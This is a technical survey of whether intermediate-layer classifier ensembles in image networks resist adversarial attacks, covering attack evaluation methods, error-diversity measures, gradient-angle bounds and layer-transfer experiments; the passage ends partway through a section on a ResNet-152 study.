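# Error diversity among intermediate-layer classifiers and adversarial robustness

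## What are intermediate-layer classifiers, and when do their errors differ?

A neural network for classifying images is a chain of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's activations, and the last layer computes one score per class. An intermediate-layer classifier, or head, is a small extra classifier that predicts the label from the activations of an earlier layer. A network can have many heads, and combining their predictions into one gives a self-ensemble, which is an ensemble whose members sit at different depths of a single network.

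Self-ensembles interest researchers working on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes. Heads at different depths sometimes make different mistakes, so if an alteration flips the last layer's prediction but not those in the middle of the network, a vote over all depths might still be correct. Whether it is depends a good deal on how the mistakes differ, and researchers use "different mistakes" for several quantities that can vary independently.

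### Heads, probes and exits

Write r(x) for the activations of one layer on the input x. The simplest head multiplies them by a matrix W, which has one row per class, and adds a constant for each class:

scores(x) = W · r(x) + b

The class with the highest score is the prediction. If training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network underneath frozen, the head is a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed using probes to measure a network at many points. Alain and Bengio kept the probes' training signal from reaching the network so that measuring it would not change it. On ResNet-50, a standard image network with sixteen blocks of layers, a probe after the first block got 94% of ImageNet validation images wrong. The error was 62% after the eleventh block and 31% after the sixteenth. Later layers can only lose information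 about the image, but they arrange what is left so that a linear classifier can use it. Alain and Bengio also averaged each feature over the image to keep the probes small, which may have reduced the accuracy of the early ones.

Exits came from the need to save computing time on easy images. In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) attached heads along the network and stopped the computation at the first head whose predicted probabilities were concentrated enough on one class. With a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of the images left at the first exit and processing ran about five times faster. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 41.5% left at the first exit and the speed roughly doubled. They trained the heads and network together by minimising a weighted sum of the losses at all exits. The branches could also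 contain convolutional layers, so an exit need not be linear.

The main choice is still whether to train the network first and freeze it before training the intermediate classifiers, or to train everything together. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) describes both methods for image networks, and *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes them for language models. The survey also includes a stopping rule that pools the weighted outputs of several classifiers, or exits. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods directly. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, with a quarter of the full computing budget, classifiers on a frozen network reached 10.2% accuracy and jointly trained ones reached 36.4%. At full budget, the frozen network did better, with 71.6% against 68.4%. Joint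 training also changed the network itself, so that its layers' activations varied along more independent directions. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the jointly trained weights ended up in a different region of the loss surface from the others.

Two heads in one network share a trunk, which is all the layers up to the shallower head, and joint training adjusts the trunk to suit both heads. Findings about error diversity among probes on a frozen network may therefore not hold for a multi-exit network, or vice versa.

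The name "intermediate layer classifier" comes from work on a different problem, distribution shift, where the test images come from a different mix or style than the training images. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained a probe at each layer on ordinary training data and measured accuracy on the subgroup of test images where accuracy was lowest. On Waterbirds, a dataset built around the shortcut of recognising water birds partly by the water behind them, the best intermediate layer reached 87.1%, compared with 79.4% for a retrained last layer. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the figures were 82.0% and 56.0%. The gains on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 were smaller, averaging 2 to 5 percentage points. They chose the best layer using a held-out validation set (for noisy CIFAR-10, half of the shifted test images), so someone without such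 data could not count on picking the right one.

So heads at different depths fail on different inputs under distribution shift. Uselis and Oh also report that the middle layers' activations move less under shift than those near the end. These findings may not carry over to attacks, because an attacker chooses the perturbation by looking at the heads, which no one does with a distribution shift.

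### Attacks, and the ways a test of them goes wrong

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the phenomenon similarly, using the example of a panda image that the network no longer labels as a panda.

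The perturbation limit, usually written epsilon, is the most an attacker may change an image. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which means the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack within this limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the usual benchmark. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss. She moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases it, clips any pixel that has passed the limit, and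 repeats. This is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has less access, typically only to the outputs.

Defenders use the same search in adversarial training, where the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates afresh during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this with a fast one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues stated the general form, which is to choose the weights that minimise the loss at the worst point within the limit around each training image. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack. The best adversarially trained entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had since reached 73.7% when Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, compared their own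 method with it.

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one such failure to rounding. When a network assigns a probability very close to 1 to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD without a direction in which to change the input. Dividing all scores by a constant restored the gradient and lowered the measured robustness without changing any predictions.

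This is a case of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist within the limit but the gradients mislead the attacker's search. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes such a defence as making the harmful perturbation harder to find without removing it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or a much larger limit does not make attacks much more successful (with no limit, an attack should always succeed). Many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did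 not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it is not proof, because the signs do not cover every case of masking.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third, FAB, is another white-box method, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries to the classifier instead of gradients. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for any new defence.

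An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence, goes beyond the minimum test. Calling an evaluation "adaptive" also guarantees little about its quality. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors. They argue that no automatic procedure can replace designing an attack for each defence. They also recommend attacking the whole defence, or something as close to it as possible, rather than a part of it, which applies directly to ensembles of heads.

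### Three things called diversity

**Different mistakes on clean inputs.** Take a set of unaltered test images and count those that both heads get right, those that only head A gets right, those that only head B gets right, and those that both get wrong. Call the counts a, b, c and d. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, give several measures that use nothing else. The disagreement rate is the share of images on which exactly one head is right, (b + c) / (a + b + c + d). The error correlation is

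ρ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

and it equals 1 when the heads fail on exactly the same images and 0 when their failures are statistically unrelated. Suppose two heads are each right on 90 of 100 images and share 5 of their 10 mistakes. Then a is 85 and b, c and d are 5 each, so the disagreement rate is 10% and ρ is 0.44. With unrelated errors they would share only 1 mistake, and the disagreement rate would be 18%.

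The disagreement rate between classifiers at different depths can be misleading, because it also rises when one classifier is less accurate. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, the probe after block eleven misclassifies 62% of images and the one after block sixteen misclassifies 31%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 31% of images, even if the weaker probe is never right where the stronger one is wrong, in which case it would add nothing to a vote.

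Low error correlation helps an ensemble on clean data because members that fail on different images can correct each other. Liu and colleagues argue that it also brings robustness to attacks, but their promising early results are for a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the ensemble's members or how it combines them.

The second property is **low transfer**, which means that images altered to fool one head rarely fool another. Measuring how often they do for every pair of heads gives a transfer matrix, with a row for each head attacked and a column for each head tested. Within one network, the off-diagonal entries are the cross-layer transfer rates.

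Szegedy and colleagues published an early matrix of this kind for separate networks trained on handwritten digits, and it can mislead in two ways. Attacks on one linear classifier produced 11.7% errors in a second one, but the second classifier already got 10% of the unaltered images wrong, so little of that figure reflects transfer. A transfer rate is most informative when it covers only images that both classifiers get right before the attack. Attacks on the second classifier produced 87.1% errors in the first, but they were also larger on average (0.10 against 0.062 in the paper's units), so size may explain some of the asymmetry. A fair matrix uses the same size limit for every attack.

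A related number comes without running any attack. Compute the gradient of each head's loss with respect to the pixels and take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At 1 they point the same way, and a small step that hurts one head hurts the other. At 0 they are at right angles, and a small step along one gradient leaves the other head's loss about where it was. The cosine describes one point and its immediate surroundings, while a PGD run covers many steps, with new gradients at each. (Kubaty and colleagues also compute a cosine, but theirs compares the training gradient from one head with the overall training gradient of the whole model, a different quantity.)

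**Resistance to a joint attack** is robust accuracy when the attacker optimises the perturbation against all heads at once, or against the ensemble's combined output. This is the measure that tests whether the ensemble is hard to fool, which is what people want to claim.

A hypothetical example shows how much the last two properties can differ. Suppose heads A and B both classify the same 100 images correctly. An attacker runs PGD against A alone, and all 100 altered images fool A, but only 20 fool B. The attacker then runs PGD on the sum of the two heads' losses, with the same perturbation limit, and fools both heads on 95 images. Even if the pair fails only when both heads are wrong, it withstands the joint attack on only 5 images, compared with the 80 that the first attack might suggest.

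For each image, the first run used only A's gradient to find a perturbed version that A misclassifies, so it was incidental whether B misclassified that version too. There are usually many other perturbed versions that A misclassifies, and a joint attack can succeed if B also misclassifies any of them within the limit. The first attack transferred to B on 20 images, which gives a lower bound on how many a good joint attack can succeed on. Attacking B alone gives an upper bound, because no joint attack can fool both heads on an image where B has no adversarial example. The transfer result is compatible with any number from 20 to that upper bound.

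A single attack can fool two heads that look diverse, as an example with two pixels shows. A head's margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the head fails when its margin drops below zero. Suppose head A's margin is 0.6 minus the change in pixel 1, head B's is 0.6 minus the change in pixel 2, and each pixel can change by up to 1. An attack on A that starts from the original image raises pixel 1 and leaves pixel 2 unchanged. Transfer is zero in both directions and the input gradients are orthogonal, so the heads look highly diverse by both measures. But an attacker can fool both heads by raising both pixels, and an L-infinity limit allows this because it applies to each pixel separately.

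Robustness also depends on how the ensemble combines its heads' scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that if it averages them, an attacker may not need to fool every head, since a single head pushed to an extreme score for the wrong class can outweigh the rest. They trained linear probes throughout a ResNet-152 and found that an attack on one layer's probe mostly fooled probes at nearby depths. Yet when they averaged the scores of all layers and attacked that average directly, it had no robust accuracy left at a perturbation limit of around 3/255, about where the last layer failed on its own. CrossMax, their rule for combining the scores, still had some accuracy left at 5/255.

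## Why might differing errors make an attack harder?

The usual case for averaging predictors comes from statistics. Suppose N predictors each make an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

s² · (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If ten predictors have unrelated errors (r = 0), their average has a tenth of the variance of a single predictor. At r = 0.5 it has 55%, and at r = 0.9 it has 91%. Each additional predictor reduces the variance by less, because the fraction never drops below r. Liu and colleagues describe unrelated errors as the best case and identical copies as the worst. They consider completely unrelated errors unrealistic, even for networks trained independently.

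The formula describes errors that vary at random. When one predictor's error is positive, another's may be negative, and the two cancel. An attacker instead searches for an input on which the errors have the same sign, and needs only one within the perturbation limit. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) makes this point about older research on ensemble diversity, which assumed that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

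Some work on attacks still uses the random-error argument. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers a majority vote among models from a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that fit the data about equally well. If an attack fools each model independently of the others, the probability that the vote fails falls exponentially with the number of models. With eleven models that each fail independently 30% of the time, the vote would fail about 8% of the time. A second theorem gives a similar bound for weakly correlated failures. But whether the failures are independent depends on the attack. They might be nearly independent if the attacker computed the perturbation on an unrelated network. A joint attack is optimised to make the models fail together, so their failures are very unlikely to be independent.

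The statistical argument about variance does apply to robustness in one setting, randomized smoothing, because the defender supplies the randomness. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the class that the model predicts most often. This makes it possible to prove that no change to the input up to a certain size, called the certified radius, alters the prediction. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) averages the outputs of several models inside this procedure, and its analysis links lower variance to a larger certified radius.

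### Ten linear heads under attack

When an attacker chooses the input, the angle between the heads' gradients matters instead of the correlation between their errors. The calculations in this part are illustrations that use invented heads.

Take a problem with two classes and N heads that all classify an image correctly, each with margin m. Suppose each margin falls linearly as the image changes, so that after a change δ head i has margin

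m − gᵢ · δ

where gᵢ points in the direction in which that head loses margin fastest. Let every gᵢ have length 1 and every pair of them have cosine c. Sizes are in the L2 norm for now, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Fooling one head alone takes a change of size m along its own gᵢ.

If the ensemble averages its heads, its margin is m − ḡ · δ, where ḡ is the average of the gᵢ. The attacker's best move is along ḡ, and she needs a change of size m / ‖ḡ‖. Multiplying out the square of ḡ gives N terms equal to 1 and N(N − 1) terms equal to c, all divided by N². So

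‖ḡ‖² = (1 + (N − 1)c) / N

and the smallest change that defeats the average is m / √((1 + (N − 1)c) / N).

This is the fraction from the variance formula, with the cosine in place of the correlation. The required attack size depends only on the fraction's square root, though. Ten heads with uncorrelated errors cut the variance tenfold, but ten heads with orthogonal gradients make the attack only 3.16 times as large. At a cosine of 0.5, most of that gain disappears. Ten heads then require an attack of size 1.35m, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 1.41m.

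Under a majority vote, an attacker needs to fool only six of ten heads. If the heads' gradients are orthogonal, she adds a step of size m for each of the six, and the steps combine to a total size of √6 · m, or about 2.45m.

| Cosine between any two of ten heads | Change that defeats the average | Change that fools six heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16m | 2.45m |
| 0.5 | 1.35m | 1.31m |
| 0.9 | 1.05m | 1.04m |

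The average does better than the vote here, but only because the heads' scores are on the same scale. If one head's scores are multiplied by ten, its predictions stay the same and it is no easier to fool, but it dominates the average. An attacker can then defeat the average with a change of 1.82m instead of 3.16m (at c = 0), while defeating the vote still takes a change of 2.45m. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) deals with the same problem by normalising the members' margins before comparing them. It also explains the benefit of an ensemble in similar terms. A model that lacks robustness has a large gradient-like term in its margin bound, and parts of these terms can cancel when models are combined. Equal weights cannot guarantee this when there are few models to choose from, so the method optimises the weights.

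Some measures of diversity make the benefit look much bigger than √N because they don't account for the attacker choosing the direction of the step. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, compute the share of directions in which a small step lowers every member's confidence in the correct class. The share is half for one model and a quarter for two with orthogonal gradients. It would be about 1 in 1,024 for ten independently trained models, whose gradients they expect to be roughly orthogonal. A random step would therefore rarely hurt all ten, but an attacker can step along ḡ from the example, which is always one of these directions when the gradients are orthogonal.

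Adam and Speciel's ideal is an ensemble for which this set is empty. Its gradients must partly oppose each other, because linearly independent gradients always leave a direction that hurts every member. For ten heads with equal cosines, the ideal cosine is −1/9, which makes the gradients add up to zero. No change would then defeat the average in the linear example, although one of size 3.67m would still fool six heads. Adam and Speciel also warn against comparing ensembles by this share alone. Three ordinary models score about 1/8 and three copies of one adversarially trained model score 1/2, which is worse, yet the copies may well be harder to fool. The share does not depend on the margin m, but ten copies of a head with margin 4m withstand a larger change than ten orthogonal heads with margin m.

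The answer changes under an L-infinity limit, which applies to each pixel separately. An attacker can therefore lower the margin by epsilon times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The benefit of using ten heads depends on how averaging their gradients changes that sum.

Suppose first that each head reads only its own tenth of the pixels, as in the two-pixel example from the previous section. All the cosines are 0, yet an attack can fool the whole ensemble at the same epsilon as a single head. In the L2 norm, it would need an epsilon larger by the full factor of 3.16, because the attacks on the ten heads would have to share one budget.

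Now suppose every head depends on every pixel, with gradient entries drawn independently from a Gaussian. The cosines are again close to 0. At each pixel the ten entries have random signs and largely cancel, so the L1 norm of the average shrinks by a factor of about √10. The attacker therefore needs an epsilon larger by the same factor, about 3.16.

A cosine of 0 may therefore bring no gain under the limit that most CIFAR-10 evaluations use. Heads on a shared trunk match neither extreme. They read the same image through the same early layers, so they do not look at separate pixels, and there is little reason to treat their gradients as independent.

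**Curvature reduces the gain further.** Real heads are not linear, and gradients that are orthogonal at the original image may turn towards each other a short distance away. Let β be the most that the gradient of the average margin can change per unit of distance. After a change of size ε in the L2 norm, the margin is at least

m − ε‖ḡ‖ − βε²/2

As long as this bound is positive, no attack of that size can succeed, so it serves as a simple certificate. The certificate is stronger when the margin is large, the gradients cancel and the curvature is low. For m = 1 and β = 0.5, one head is certifiably safe up to a change of 0.83, and ten heads with orthogonal gradients are safe up to 1.47. That is a gain of a factor of 1.77, compared with 3.16 without curvature. Even if the gradients cancelled completely, the guarantee would hold only for changes smaller than 2.

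### Directions that separate models share

These examples assumed an angle between the gradients. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can find many directions that fool all of a set of trained classifiers. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured this by counting how many mutually orthogonal changes to the same image fool a network.

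The argument starts from a lemma about a linear approximation of the loss. If a change of size m is enough to fool a linear head, the lemma implies that an attacker with a budget of ε has (ε/m)² orthogonal directions that fool it, rounded down and capped at the number of pixels. An attacker with just enough budget has one such direction, and an attacker with five times as much has 25. A larger budget therefore makes it far more likely that one of these directions also fools a second classifier.

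On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed changes of size 5 in the L2 norm, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one fully connected network they found 44 orthogonal directions per image on average, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. The directions spanned a region of adversarial examples, and a random change from that region fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks they found 15 directions, only 2 of which also fooled the second network. Random changes from the region these directions spanned still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

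Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. They moved from an image in an adversarial direction and reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63, still small compared with a perturbation limit of 5.

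Some of this overlap seems to come from the data. For the task of telling threes from sevens, they moved each digit towards the average image of the other class by a distance of 4, without using any model's gradient. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. They prove that such a shift fools a classifier with non-zero probability if the classifier has the form

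w · φ(x) + b

where φ stands for the layers before the final linear one, and if φ roughly preserves the direction of the shift. (There is also a condition on w, which all of their models met.) A linear probe at any depth has exactly this form. If every layer up to some depth preserved the shift, it would threaten all the probes up to there, however different their weights. This extension to probes is an inference, since they tested only whole networks, and the condition on φ did not hold for the convolutional one.

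Perturbations can also transfer poorly between models. In another experiment, they edited two pixels at the centre of each digit so that the product of their values revealed the class. A quadratic model could use this product, but a linear model could not. Before the edit, the same perturbations fooled both models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, perturbations for one did not work on the other, though each model was still easy to fool individually. To fool both at once, an attacker had to combine the two perturbations. If these are orthogonal and have L2 sizes a and b, the combination has size √(a² + b²), which is at most about 1.4 times the larger of the two.

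All of these measurements compare models that share no layers, and most record how well an attack on one model transfers to another. None measures a joint attack on two heads of one network. Heads on a shared trunk could share more adversarial directions than separate networks do, since any change that corrupts the trunk's activations reaches every head above it, but this study's results don't show how many more.

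### What the angle between gradients can guarantee

A small step along one head's gradient barely affects a head whose gradient is orthogonal to it. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) makes the same point about attackers restricted to a whole subspace orthogonal to a classifier's gradient. In experiments, the cosine between two models' input gradients tracks transfer fairly well. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis and colleagues, 2018) found that, on the task of separating eights from nines, models with more similar input gradients also had more similar adversarial perturbations, and the correlation was statistically significant. The paper calls the cosine a relative measure because transfer also depends on the size of the target model's gradient. A model with a large gradient loses its margin quickly even when the attack is poorly aligned with that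 gradient.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, show that the cosine can also fail badly. Picture two decision boundaries that zigzag finely and run right next to each other. Their gradients can be orthogonal almost everywhere, yet any perturbation that crosses one soon crosses the other. What rules this out is smoothness, meaning a limit β on how fast the gradient of the loss can change. (The name stands for "Transferability Reduced Smooth", a training method built on this idea, and an ensemble they trained for low cosine alone had no robust accuracy left in several of their tests.)

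They prove an upper bound for targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong class. For two models F and G and L2 changes of size up to ε, the probability that the attack moves both models from the correct class to the target class is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

The numerator is the sum of the two models' average losses on unaltered images. In the denominator, ℓ is the smallest loss either model has for the target class on any unaltered image, S is the highest cosine between the two models' loss gradients for any input and label, and B is the largest size of either gradient. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

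Yang and colleagues outline the proof, and the steps can be filled in roughly as follows:

1. A model switches to the target class only when the loss for that class drops below the loss for the correct class.
2. A change of size ε can raise the correct class's loss by at most εB, plus a term for curvature. It can lower the target class's loss by at most εB times the cosine of the angle between the change and the best direction for that model, again plus curvature.
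3. If the best directions for F and G are at an angle θ, no change can be closer than θ/2 to both. For at least one of the models, the cosine in step 2 is therefore no higher than cos(θ/2), which equals √((1 + S)/2) when S is the cosine of θ.
4. That model can only switch if its loss on the correct class was already at least as large as the denominator. With a low average loss, this is true of few images.

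These steps do not depend on how the attacker found the change. By this reasoning, the bound covers both an attack that transfers from one model to the other and a joint attack that pushes both models to the same wrong class. A measured transfer rate is not guaranteed to apply to both.

The angle between the gradients affects the bound less than one might hope. Going from parallel to orthogonal gradients lowers the factor after εB from 2 to 1.71. In a hypothetical example with ℓ = 5, εB = 2, βε² = 0.5 and average losses that sum to 0.1, the bound is 20% for parallel gradients and 9% for orthogonal ones. If βε² rises to 1.5, the bound for orthogonal gradients exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

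A matching lower bound has the form C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the lowest cosine between the gradients and C and k are positive for typical models. When the two models' gradients are well aligned, an effective attack on one must often work on the other. Smoothness also raises this lower bound, so smoother heads make transfer more certain, not less, if their gradients stay aligned.

The theorem is hard to apply to a real network because it uses worst-case quantities. Measuring cosines on test images gives a sample or an average, while S is a maximum over all inputs and labels, so one place where the gradients align is enough to bring it close to 1. The theorem also assumes an L2 limit on the change. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 numbers, the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.74, and the curvature term grows with the square of this.

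The theorem does not require F and G to be separate networks, so it also holds for two heads of one network. But it takes S and β as given, and does not establish that training can lower S without losing accuracy. When two heads share a trunk, their input gradients pass through the same early layers, which may keep S high (see the next section). The theorem also concerns only the case where both heads fail, while an ensemble that averages their scores can fail even when one head is still right.

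### Two networks on hard pairs of images

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) note that adversarial training makes a network's scores change more slowly as the image changes, so the network has trouble separating two similar images from different classes. They call two such images an ambiguous pair and prove that, under certain assumptions, two networks combined make fewer errors on these pairs than one network does.

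The two images in the pair are close enough that a network's score for any class differs by at most 1/J between them, where J is a number above 2. If the network classifies the first image correctly with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J, it must give the same class a score of at least 0.5 on the second image. That class is wrong for the second image, so the network misclassifies the second image.

Averaging two networks' scores can correct their errors if each network is right on a different image. In Deng and Mu's toy example, the first network gives the correct class a score of 0.90 on one image and 0.36 on the other, while the second gives 0.37 and 0.89. The averages are 0.635 and 0.625, so with two classes, both images are classified correctly.

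To turn this into a theorem, they let p be the probability that a network classifies an image from a pair correctly, and show that the ensemble has a lower expected error than a single network if p is above 42.5%. At p = 50%, their formulas give an expected error of 62.5% for one network and at most 57.8% for two. The proof assumes error diversity by multiplying the two networks' success probabilities as if they were independent, which makes the networks likely to succeed on different images. Two copies of the same network would always succeed on the same images, so combining them would not lower the expected error.

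The proof also treats a single network's successes on the two images as independent, although it has just shown that they are mutually exclusive. With this corrected, the conclusion still holds, and the threshold is lower. One network has an expected error of 1 − p and two networks have at most 1 − 3p², so the ensemble has a lower expected error whenever p is above one third.

The assumption about scores is harder to avoid. In the toy example, the averaged scores change by 0.26 from one image to the other, as much as each network's scores do. A single network with the same moderate scores as the average would therefore also get both images right. The theorem excludes such networks by assuming that a network gives a high score when it is right and a lower one when it is wrong. Deng and Mu checked some of the theorem's assumptions on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. In three ensembles trained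 with their own method, between 20% and 50% of the individual networks' correct predictions had a score below 0.5, which does not fit the assumption about scores. Their estimates of p for three earlier training methods ranged from 41.9%, slightly under the threshold, to 50.4%.

The larger gap is that the theorem does not model an attacker. It averages errors over pairs of images already in a dataset, as a stand-in for attacked images, and never takes the worst change within a limit. This makes it closer to the variance formula than to the calculation with linear heads. Deng and Mu acknowledge that it covers only two fully connected networks, and they plan to extend it to more networks and other architectures. Even then, heads on a shared trunk would pose a separate difficulty. If the trunk maps the two images of a pair to nearly the same activations, every head has trouble telling them apart,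 so the heads' successes can no longer be treated as independent.

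## Do attacks carry over between classifiers at different depths?

The chain rule shows exactly what two heads on a shared trunk have in common, but not how often an attack on one head also fools another. Experiments on that question have produced conflicting results.

### One trunk, one Jacobian

The Jacobian J of a network's first k layers is a matrix with one row for each activation of layer k and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which its row's activation changes with its column's pixel value, so a small change δ to the image changes the activations by about Jδ.

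Let u be the gradient of the layer-k head's loss with respect to the activations of layer k. By the chain rule, the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels is

Jᵀu

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. For a head at a deeper layer, the Jacobian from the pixels is MJ, where M is the Jacobian of the layers between the two heads. If w is the gradient of the deeper head's loss with respect to the activations it reads, its pixel gradient is

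(MJ)ᵀw = Jᵀ(Mᵀw) = Jᵀv

Here v = Mᵀw is the gradient of the deeper head's loss with respect to layer k's activations. The pixel gradient of every head from layer k upwards is therefore Jᵀ times some vector, with the same J for all of them.

The cosine between the two pixel gradients is

(u · Kv) / √((u · Ku)(v · Kv)), with K = JJᵀ

If the trunk amplifies all directions equally, K is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the cosine is the same at the pixels as at layer k. Real trunks probably amplify some directions much more than others, which can make orthogonal gradients nearly parallel.

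In an invented example with two pixels and two activations, each activation depends on its own pixel, and the first is ten times as sensitive as the second. The two heads' gradients at layer k are u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), which are orthogonal. But at the pixels the gradients become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98, so changing the first pixel lowers both heads' margins almost as fast as possible.

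The trunk can also make the gradients less similar. With v = (−1, 1), the cosine at the pixels is −0.98, and a step that raises one head's loss lowers the other's. This requires u and v to have opposite signs at the sensitive activation. Two heads trained on the same labels seem more likely to agree on the sign, though the chain rule doesn't require it. Sharing J doesn't force the gradients to be similar either. If layer k has at least as many activations as the image has pixel values, and J has full rank, any pair of pixel gradients is possible for some choice of u and v.

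**An attack that fools an early head may have little effect on later ones.** An input perturbation δ changes the activations at layer k by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of those activations with respect to the input. To a first approximation, this raises a later head's loss by v · Jδ, where v is the gradient of that loss with respect to the layer-k activations. This increase can be close to zero even when the early head fails completely. A linear probe is trained on a frozen network, so it may rely on directions that predict the label but that later layers don't use. In a residual network such as a ResNet, each block adds its output to its input, so a change that the blocks don't act on can persist through many layers without affecting later heads that give it no weight.

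An attack on a late head can also fail against an early one. The attack must change the activations at the early head's layer, k, because two images with identical activations there would get identical scores from every later head. But this change can be small, or lie in a direction that does not affect the early head's scores, and then grow in the layers between the two heads.

**A single change to the shared activations can also affect every later head.** Suppose an attacker finds a perturbation within the limit that gives a photo of a dog exactly the same layer-k activations as a photo of a cat. Every head from layer k upwards then gives the perturbed dog photo the same scores as the cat photo, because its output depends on the image only through those activations.

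The attacker needs only an approximate match. Suppose head i scores "cat" above "dog" by a margin of mᵢ on the cat photograph, and this margin changes by at most Cᵢ per unit of distance between layer-k activations. The head then misclassifies the altered dog photograph whenever that photograph's activations are within mᵢ/Cᵢ of the cat photograph's. If the attacker gets within the smallest of these distances, all the later heads misclassify the altered photograph.

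This kind of attack doesn't cover the heads below layer k, which is the best reason to hope that early heads help. To cover every head, the attacker would have to match activations at the first head, where the activations still hold most of the image's detail. Two different photographs may be too far apart there for a change of 8/255 to make their activations match. But early heads are also the least accurate, so they misclassify many images even without an attack. Matching activations is also only one kind of joint attack, and others may be much easier.

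Separate networks have some protection against transferred attacks that heads on a shared trunk lack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks on the input image with attacks on a classifier's internal activations. Universal image attacks, which use one perturbation for many images, worked about as well on other classifiers as on the one they were optimised for, or slightly less well. Attacks on the activations transferred much worse. Of these, attacks at layer 1 transferred best, possibly because the networks' activations have diverged less at that depth. Heads on a shared trunk have no such divergence up to layer k, because Jδ is the same vector for every head above that layer.

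### A three-way split in a ResNet-152

Fort and Lakshminarayanan directly measured how well attacks transfer between layers. They took a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a linear probe on each layer for one epoch. Each probe took as input all of its layer's activations, flattened into a vector.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan first attacked the final classifier on 128 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, aiming each attack at a particular wrong class. The probes lost only a little accuracy at every depth except the last few layers. The average probability of the target class also stayed low until the very last layers. If an attack made the final classifier classify a dog as a car, for example, the probes at most layers would still classify it as a dog. They suggest using this to detect that someone has tampered with an image, or as a defence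 that recovers the right answer, which they call strictly harder.

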